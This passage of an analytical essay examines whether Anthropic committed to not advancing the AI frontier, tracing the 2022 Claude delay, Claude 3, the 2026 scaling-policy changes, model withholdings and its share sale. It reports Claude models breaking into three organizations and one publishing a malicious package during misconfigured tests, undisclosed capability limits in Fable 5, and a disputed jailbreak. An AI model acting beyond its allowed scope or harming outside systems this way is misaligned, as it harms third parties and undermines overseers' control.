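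Gwern thought the two could be reconciled, because a company can be far ahead of newcomers without selling its best model. If Anthropic and one rival led the field, each could hold back improvements and release them whenever a third company spent billions trying to catch up, and that threat would discourage others from trying. Gwern compared this to Intel and AMD, which for years dominated the market for computer processors. The deck does refer to "companies" in the plural, and a model ten times as capable as those of April 2023 would not necessarily have been ahead of other models 18 months later.

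Others in the thread doubted that investors would put in billions if Anthropic had told them it would never sell a substantially better product than its main competitor. Gwern replied that OpenAI had raised far more after advising its investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation." That is a fair point about what investors will tolerate, but OpenAI published its warning, while nobody has produced a document in which Anthropic told its investors about a rule on releases.

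Another participant defended the deck as ordinary salesmanship and speculated that it might have drawn money away from more dangerous companies. Someone replied that OpenAI did not seem to have had trouble raising money, and that telling investors no one will be able to catch you while planning not to get ahead goes well beyond exaggeration. If both accounts of Anthropic's plans were accurate and complete, one audience was badly misinformed. More likely, Anthropic emphasized different parts of a flexible plan to different people.

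According to Cliffipedia, an online encyclopedia, Amazon announced in September 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google committed $2 billion the next month. Together, these commitments were more than eight times what Anthropic had raised by the time it first trained Claude. Holding back a model would now cost Anthropic more, because it had to earn a return on that money.

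### Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic announced the Claude 3 models on 4 March 2024. From smallest to largest, they were Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic wrote that Opus outperformed its peers on most of the common tests and described it as "leading the frontier of general intelligence." The company also argued that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes, and promised frequent updates over the following months.

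The press largely took this at face value. Slashdot's *Anthropic Releases New Version of Claude That Beats GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra* described the launch as a new high point for commercial chatbots, "at least on paper". Perrigo later called Claude 3 the most capable public system of its time "by some measures".

The measures favored Opus partly because Anthropic's table mostly compared it with the original GPT-4 from March 2023. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, and a participant in *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* found that it scored higher than Opus on every test they had both taken. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo. The table also left out models that rivals had announced but not yet released, such as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic put those comparisons in a separate document.

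Opus probably did lead on one hard test of graduate-level science questions, GPQA, but GPT-4 Turbo had no published score there. On 267 word puzzles that another participant ran, GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3. In blind comparisons of chatbot answers, people preferred Opus to the early versions of GPT-4 but not to Turbo. One participant who had seen no substantial advance in the scores still found Opus noticeably better at coding and mathematics after a day of use, and concluded that it moved the frontier "at least a little."

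Opus was therefore about level with the best public model, and possibly a little better at some work. It came out a year after GPT-4, when OpenAI was presumably training something stronger. Under Moskovitz's version of the assurance, Anthropic could argue that Opus was not a meaningful advance. Under Gwern's version, whether Opus broke the assurance depends on whether a model that is better in some comparisons and worse in others counts as second-best. The advertising is harder to excuse, because a company that wanted to avoid alarming its rivals would not claim to lead the frontier.

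### The charge of a broken promise

One critic argued that Anthropic had either misled people by claiming that Claude 3 outperformed its peers or, if the claim was true, misled those it had led to believe that it would not push the frontier. Anthropic has a partial defense, because a model can beat the competitors in a table without advancing the state of the art by much. The critic also complained more broadly that safety-minded engineers were more likely to work for a company they thought was not racing, and that Anthropic had benefited from this belief without correcting it.

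Hubinger answered that he had never gotten that impression while studying the company's strategy before he joined. He remembered a plan that was "more amorphous", and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 had since made it clearer. On his reading, the policy lets Anthropic build and release stronger models as long as its safety measures keep up. The critic replied that the policy would fit a company that stays behind the frontier equally well, because it did not mention that Anthropic's position had changed. Nothing in the policy prevented the release of Claude 3, but a reader who already believed the earlier assurance had no reason to think the policy replaced it.

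Hubinger later attributed the belief to an "honest miscommunication coupled to a game of telephone". Distortion through retelling could well explain the rumor among people who had never dealt with Anthropic, but not the accounts of Gwern and Moskovitz, who spoke to Amodei directly. Either they misunderstood him, he expressed himself badly, or he meant it and later changed his mind.

*Anthropic AI made the right call* also includes a reader's list of three possible explanations, without a conclusion about which was true. Anthropic's staff may have actively spread the idea, known that people believed it and let them because it helped the company, or not noticed. The last could be true of some staff before March 2024, but not of the company afterwards, because its own employees were taking part in the forums where the argument took place. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the next model, still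 complained that Anthropic had not clarified what it had committed to. A short statement would have settled the question, and its absence is the best evidence that the company preferred to leave it vague.

The post *Anthropic AI made the right call* defended the release on other grounds. If OpenAI alone had the best model, it could charge high prices and attract most of the investment. With several companies at the same level, investors would not know who would win and would expect lower profits, so OpenAI would get less money. This could be a good reason to release Claude 3, though competition may also have brought more money into AI overall. But as the first reply pointed out, the argument doesn't address whether Anthropic had told people it would do something else.

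The most thorough version of the charge is the November 2025 critique that mentions Singh. Its author argues that Anthropic's leaders gave the assurance to many people, including prospective employees, and that later models routinely advanced the frontier. If the strategy had changed because circumstances had, he wrote, the company should at least have said so. One reader, who disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, objected that the critique made too little allowance for leaders who change their minds and mixed evidence with inference. That is a reasonable complaint about the critique as a whole, but the point about disclosure still holds, because leaders who change their minds can tell the people who relied on them.

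Another participant in the 2024 argument guessed that Anthropic had intended not to push the frontier, but dropped the idea in late 2022 or early 2023, perhaps because of ChatGPT. This explanation fits the dates best, since Gwern's conversation came before ChatGPT and the pitch deck came after it. Amodei probably described a real plan in 2022, in firmer terms than he wanted to be held to, and later abandoned it without announcing the change.

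### Intentions, expectations and commitments

Much of the disagreement comes from using "commitment" for three different things. An intention is what someone plans to do, and it can change without anyone else noticing. An expectation is what other people think that person will do, and it can be mistaken even if nobody has lied. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costly. A commitment is credible if others believe that the person will follow through.

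| Evidence | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's podcast remarks against racing ahead | Intention | He gave his opinion of what Anthropic should do and did not bind it to a rule |
| The March 2023 post, in which Anthropic says it does not want to speed up AI progress | Intention | It is a wish that explains why the company keeps some research unpublished |
| The employee's remark about staying off the actual front | Intention | It is a secondhand description of strategy |
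| Gwern's account of October 2022 | Expectation | It is Gwern's understanding of a policy that Amodei described in private |
| Moskovitz's account | Expectation, possibly a commitment | He understood it as a commitment, but Amodei's exact words are not public |
| The 2023 pitch deck | Intention | Anthropic told investors what it planned to build |
| The Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 | Commitment | Anthropic published it under its own name, but it covers safeguards and not the company's place in the race |

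Moskovitz's account is the hardest to classify. A private promise to an investor can be a commitment if breaking it would lose the company his support, but in this case the loss seems to have been small. In Stratechery's October 2025 *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, he said that he was a board observer at Anthropic, which normally means attending board meetings without a vote. He described a "super real tension" in paying for safety research at companies that also create dangerous abilities, and said that he had not resolved it. He did not mention the assurance. Others reacted more strongly. Asked about sharing research ideas with Anthropic, one participant in the 2024 argument planned to stop for a while. Neither reaction would do much to restrain a company worth billions of dollars.

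This definition measures how far outsiders can rely on a statement, but it does little to show whether breaking the statement is wrong. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of a casual assurance could fairly feel deceived, even if the company lost nothing by dropping it. But the assurance was much weaker than the constraint some outsiders took it for. One participant in a related discussion proposed a middle category, a policy that a company may change as long as it clearly tells everyone when it does. If Anthropic had stated its 2022 plan that way, it could have released Claude 3 with an explanation and avoided most of the argument.

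Staff at Anthropic seem to take the written rules more seriously. Responding to another critique, an employee who joined in 2021 said they had personal written limits, and gave a severe or willful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of something that would make them quit. The sample of limits they shared did not include releasing the most capable model. Anthropic changed the Responsible Scaling Policy too, in 2026.

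### Whether the 2022 decision implied a promise

The decision to hold Claude back helped people believe the assurance. Gwern believed it because of the conversation with Amodei, but added that the releases of Claude 1 and Claude 2 "always seemed to match that policy". Claude 2 could take in much more text at once than other good public models, but it was substantially weaker than GPT-4. The same decision gave Anthropic the reputation for restraint that Perrigo describes, which reached many people who had never spoken to Amodei.

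*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) helps explain why an act can be so persuasive. Research on credibility usually focuses on stated commitments, which people would like to benefit from without having to keep. The paper suggests also asking how to judge trustworthiness when no one has made an explicit commitment. People who admired the 2022 delay were making this kind of judgment when they took it as a costly signal.

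But an act doesn't come with a rule attached, and observers have to guess which rule produced it. Anthropic's conduct up to the end of 2023 fits at least three:

- Never release a model better than the best public one.
- Do not be the first to show the public what a chat assistant can do.
- Release a model when it is safe enough and the company can serve it.

Only the first rule would have stopped Anthropic from releasing Claude 3, or at least from claiming that it led the frontier. It is also the rule a company would lose the most by keeping, and the 2022 decision is no better evidence for it than for the others. Amodei's later explanation, that Anthropic waited until someone else had released a model, is closest to the second rule, which no longer prohibited anything once ChatGPT was out.

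## How Anthropic held back in 2026, and on what conditions

The Responsible Scaling Policy contained the one published promise that could have forced Anthropic to give up an advantage, a commitment to stop developing and deploying stronger models if it could not make them safe enough. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Over the next nine months it kept one model from general release, withdrew two others because of a government order, halted some of its tests and training, and called on the industry to slow down. It then sold shares to the public and had to tell investors how much restraint to expect.

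### The pledge to pause

In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI writes that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this a binary trigger, because past a set threshold the company would stop training unless it could be certain of safety.

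Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that trigger. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a voluntary framework and wrote that more than two years of using it had revealed its shortcomings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now opens with recommendations for the whole industry. The company's own duties come next and are largely to publish a roadmap for its safety work, write Risk Reports on its models and have outsiders review them. An appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" sets out how Anthropic will respond to its rivals. *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, explained that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

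Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead of its nearest rival and needs six months to make its next model safe. It can pause for four months and still be level with the rival. If it pauses for all six, the rival is ahead for the last two, which is bad for everyone if the rival is less careful. Under the old pledge, Anthropic would have paused for the full six months. The new policy doesn't require a company with no lead to pause.

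The formal change was smaller than it looked. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that earlier versions had always let the company revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The writer admitted that readers could easily have gotten the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and expected some to be upset. Outsiders had made a similar complaint about Claude 3. This time, though, Anthropic had published the promise, so anyone could see it being withdrawn.

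Breaking the promise does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much. Financial Express put its valuation at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, after a $65 billion funding round. Investors either did not mind the change or cared much more about the company's growth. Criticism was loudest nine months later, just before the share sale.

### The argument against pausing alone

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's main argument from the new policy. If one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without strong ones, the world could end up less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible developers would also lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and now chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral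 commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

The argument assumes that rivals would carry on whatever Anthropic did. OpenAI's behavior in 2022 supports this, since rumors of a competing chatbot were apparently enough to make it hurry. But rivals have also followed Anthropic's example by writing their own safety frameworks after 2023, and GovAI notes that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic therefore cannot be sure that a pause would have no effect on other companies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon set off a discussion across the industry in September 2026 when he quit and wrote that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives." A pause by the whole company would have been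 much bigger news.

Anthropic also assumes that its absence would let less careful companies set the pace. Whether it would depends on Anthropic's position relative to its competitors. If it is well behind, the leaders will hardly notice that it has paused. If it is level with a rival, the rival may speed up to take its customers, or may relax because it faces less competition. If it is clearly ahead, its pause holds back the frontier until someone catches up. This is a reasonable argument for pausing when Anthropic has a lead, but a weaker one for never pausing without a lead, since a pause might do little harm if Anthropic is well behind or if a level rival relaxes.

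The claim about safety research is partly true. A company can study the models it already has without training a stronger one, as Anthropic did with Claude in 2022, and Anthropic is in no danger of running out of money to pay researchers. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. But Anthropic believes that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so after a pause of a year or two its researchers might be studying problems that no longer mattered.

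Keeping Anthropic in front makes the world safer only if it is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and critics have concentrated on this point. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, declared in a short open letter that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", as Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) reports in Portuguese. The letter accuses Anthropic of using its image to attract investors and staff while weakening its commitments and lobbying for rules that suit it. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Others are less neutral, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development. Exame points out that the letter is about the company's conduct and is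 not a technical test of its models.

Another weakness of the argument is that any developer could use it. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, each has the same reason to keep going and nobody pauses, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. The usual way out is a rule that binds everyone. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently said that no company could slow down alone without regulators.

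Anthropic's case therefore depends a good deal on whether it works for strong shared rules, and its record is mixed. It supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, but it also gave Congress a draft bill that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, strongly criticized. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin objected that the bill would override much of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Thezvi thought the bill had good parts but was not clearly better than no bill.

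### Whether the first Claude would have qualified

Under version 3.0, Anthropic would not have had to hold back the first Claude, because it probably had no significant lead over OpenAI, which finished training GPT-4 in summer 2022. Anthropic's claim to have been ahead of the public state of the art doesn't change this, because competitors could have had stronger models they hadn't released.

Earlier versions of the policy would probably not have required Anthropic to hold Claude back either. The policy addresses catastrophic harm from a model, whereas Amodei's stated worry was how rivals would react. The 2022 decision was also narrower than a pause, because Anthropic kept training and testing Claude and withheld only the product.

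Even so, Kaplan's reasoning is close to Amodei's in 2022. As in the stag hunt, waiting made sense in the summer of 2022, when no company had released a good chat assistant, but it no longer did by 2026, when competitors were "blazing ahead". On this reading, Anthropic has followed one principle throughout, but the circumstances in which that principle would lead it to wait have almost disappeared.

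The two decisions still differ on the value of being first. In 2022 what mattered was whether the public had already seen such a model, and a company could help by declining to go first even if its rivals were just as capable. Under the 2026 policy, what matters is how far ahead Anthropic is, and a lead makes restraint worthwhile. Calvin criticizes Anthropic for, among other things, its comment after the White House agreement on AI in September that "you can't do safety from second place". In 2022, though, Anthropic did its safety work while giving OpenAI the chance to go first.

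### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld a model from general release again in April 2026, six weeks after it published version 3.0. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, was very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic explained in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares, that because of these abilities it at first gave access only to selected organizations, for cybersecurity work. It called the arrangement Project Glasswing.

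A model that can find security holes is useful both to the people who maintain the software and to criminals, and whoever has it first has the advantage. If maintainers get it some months early, they can fix many of the holes before attackers have a similar tool. Early access works only if no rival is selling an equally capable model, and Anthropic evidently believed none was.

Mythos is therefore a clear case of Anthropic holding back a model because of the danger. The decision also fits version 3.0 well, because Anthropic was apparently far enough ahead to wait. No rule required it to hold back, which is some evidence against critics' view that the February change ended restraint.

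Anthropic had kept the first Claude quiet in 2022, but in 2026 it announced Mythos and said the model was too capable for general release. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-2 in 2019. If Amodei was right in 2022 that showing people what a model can do starts a race, the Mythos announcement probably added to the one already under way. Anthropic may have thought the race was so far along that one more announcement made no difference. Software maintainers also could hardly have prepared without knowing what was coming.

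According to thezvi, Amodei listed the delay among Anthropic's costly choices in a reply to Calvin, along with its filters against biological misuse, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, its support for export controls and its clash with the US Department of War. Amodei added that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. Thezvi agrees that the choices cost Anthropic a substantial amount and does not believe they were schemes, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. A chip shortage may have been one such consideration for Mythos. Anthropic signed several large deals for more computing power between May and October, and a company short of chips gives up less by limiting access to a model that needs a lot of computing power.

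Anthropic's accounts show little sign that the delay cost it money. It raised the $65 billion in May, while Mythos was still restricted. It made an operating profit of $974 million from April to June, and its first-half revenue was $16.28 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Anthropic would probably have earned more by selling Mythos to everyone, but unlike in 2022, it had other products to sell while it waited.

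### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, together with the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had guardrails meant to stop people from using its most dangerous abilities, and it also had limits that Anthropic had not told users about. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company backed down after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Nobody outside Anthropic had objected to the secrecy of 2022, because Claude had no paying customers then, and customers want to know what a developer has held back from the model they buy.

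On 12 June, within days of the release, the US government barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using either model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the order came from the Department of Commerce. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect at once and it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*.

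The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety restrictions. According to Agentpedia, a website whose timeline relies on press reports, the stated trigger was a jailbreak that could turn the models into unrestricted tools for cyberattacks. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw. Anthropic replied that nobody had shown it evidence of a broad or universal jailbreak. Outsiders cannot easily tell who was right. Narrow jailbreaks that work on a few requests are common in AI models, but a universal one in a model with strong hacking skills would be serious.

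Politics may also have played a part. The administration had already moved to restrict Anthropic's government business because the company opposed the use of AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Courts were divided on the dispute months later. A judge ruled largely in Anthropic's favor in August, and an appeals court upheld a separate decision to label the company a supply-chain risk in September. Anthropic's refusal to drop its objections is a better example of sacrifice than the suspension, since the company could have kept a large customer by dropping them.

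The government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, according to Agentpedia. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Anthropic did not choose to hold Fable 5 back, so the episode is not evidence of its willingness to do so. Anthropic had judged its guardrails good enough for a release, but the government disagreed, whereas in 2022 nobody outside the company was in a position to disagree with its decision.

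### Breaches during testing

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. The company had set up the tests incorrectly, so attacks meant for an exercise reached real targets. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and it ran on 15 systems.

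Anthropic then halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and, for several weeks, paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes both steps.

Anthropic made this pause without waiting to see whether rivals would do the same, which is the best evidence from 2026 against the view that the company will no longer slow down alone. But it paused only part of its training, only for weeks, and after its models had already done damage. Even a company that cared only about lawsuits would have had good reason to stop then. Unlike the 2022 and Mythos decisions, the pause did not withhold any product from customers.

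Anthropic's explanations of the incidents have varied. In a letter to Congress, it wrote that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence that the models had bad goals. It later walked the letter back, according to thezvi. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the incidents in its prospectus as an example of how autonomous AI can lead to unintended results. The two explanations are compatible, since a faulty test gave the models an opportunity and they took it. But the emphasis matters for deciding what to pause, because repairing the test setup is enough only if the models' behavior was not also at fault. If it was, Anthropic had reason to look at how it trains them, as its pause in the riskier training suggests it did.

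### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei answered Coxon's resignation with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026. He proposed three steps for slowing AI down: placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on how fast they advance, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Altman promised that OpenAI would also take in evaluators.

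Embedded evaluators make it harder for a company to hide what it is doing, although they do not directly slow it down. They address a weakness of the 2022 decision, for which outsiders had only the word of people with a stake in it. In one early result, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. The finding was unflattering, which suggests that Anthropic wanted more than good publicity when it invited the evaluators.

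Anthropic's call to slow down depends on other companies. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will bring in the evaluators but will not slow frontier development on its own, because it thinks slowing down is useful only if the whole industry does it. Its condition in February also depended on other companies, but it was a lead over them rather than an industry agreement.

The essay improves on the silent waiting of 2022 because Amodei told rivals publicly that he wanted everyone to slow down together. But he had stopped waiting himself, and a rival could reasonably doubt an offer from a company still moving as fast as it could.

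Rivals had some reason for doubt. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A week after the essay, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported, citing three unnamed people, that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum before its share sale. On 22 September, only ten days after Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, which thezvi rated as clearly the best model available. The launch broke no commitment, because Amodei had not promised to stop releasing models while he waited for an agreement.

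### The episodes compared with 2022

| Episode | What Anthropic held back | Reason | Did a rival have an equal? | Who kept access | Cost | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | The chat assistant | Race, by Amodei's account; readiness probably helped | Yes, at OpenAI | Staff, friends and invited testers | Small on 2022 forecasts, perhaps billions in hindsight | ChatGPT's launch |
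| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General release | Danger (cyberattacks) | Apparently not | Selected organizations in Project Glasswing | About two months of wider sales | Anthropic released Fable 5, with guardrails |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Both models, on government orders | Danger, as the government judged it | Unclear | Nobody, then selected US organizations for Mythos 5 | 18 days of sales | The government lifted its order |
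| Halts, summer 2026 | Outside cyber tests and riskier training, but no product | Danger, and faulty tests | Unclear | Customers kept the models on sale | Several weeks of some training | Anthropic paused the training for a limited time |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Nothing | Race and danger | Yes, GPT-6 Astra | Everyone | Outside scrutiny | Does not apply |

Mythos Preview is the only finished model that Anthropic chose to keep from the public in 2026. Anthropic withheld it because of its capabilities, when apparently no other model matched it, and ended the delay by releasing a similar model with guardrails. In 2022, Anthropic held back its first Claude model because of what rivals might do. One rival had a comparable model, and that rival ended the delay.

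There is no clear case since 2022 of Anthropic withholding a product to avoid a race. This doesn't prove that it has stopped caring about races, because that reason for withholding applies only to the first company to show the public something new. Mythos was Anthropic's best opportunity to hold back for that reason, but the company announced it.

Several of Calvin's complaints suggest that Anthropic is speeding up. It has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, started a team to design its own chips and devoted a great deal of computing power to accelerating its research, and Claude now "leads" 26% of the work of developing AI there. The evidence that Anthropic is holding back is mostly about what it declines to sell and to whom, while the evidence against this is mostly about how fast it builds. In 2022 it was easier to confuse limiting sales with building slowly, because almost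 nobody could see how fast Anthropic was building.

### What Anthropic told shareholders

Anthropic (2026) filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October and planned to list its shares on Nasdaq. In a passage that Hindustan Times quotes, the company gives an unusually stark warning that AI systems pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse them or let them act with too much autonomy. Thezvi nevertheless found that the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He describes the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports its claim that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Because of the same process, METR's evaluators had reported that Anthropic was moving twice as fast.

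The prospectus also shows how much more expensive waiting has become. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, "regardless of actual usage". Another agreement, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Each month's bill will be more than four times what Anthropic had raised in total when it held back the first Claude. If Anthropic paused training, many of these chips would still handle customers' requests, but it would have to pay for the rest even if they sat idle.

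The 2022 decision has become part of the company's public story. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, reports that the founders told investors there was one decision they were prepared to make again. This was presumably the decision to hold Claude back, since the article is about letting ChatGPT go first. Singh adds that when staff discussed a release on Slack in the summer of 2022, some worried that nobody would properly test the second or third chatbot once the first was out. If that is right, others at Anthropic shared Amodei's fear of a race.

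Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and by the end of the day the company was worth $1.75 trillion. At the opening ceremony Amodei said that Anthropic would pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Taken literally, this restores the commitment the company gave up in February, because he did not make it conditional on a lead or an agreement with rivals. But he gave no threshold, and a promise made at a ceremony is a weaker guide than a prospectus, where a false statement can expose a company to lawsuits. On television the same day he compared AI's progress to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200, and suggested driving at 90, which is still half as fast again as before.

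Some former allies no longer believe such assurances. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Most of the admiration for the 2022 decision had come from that movement.

Shareholders have little power to make Anthropic hurry. A single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, though thezvi calculates that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If Anthropic again has to choose between releasing a model and waiting, the same seven people as in 2022 will largely make the choice.
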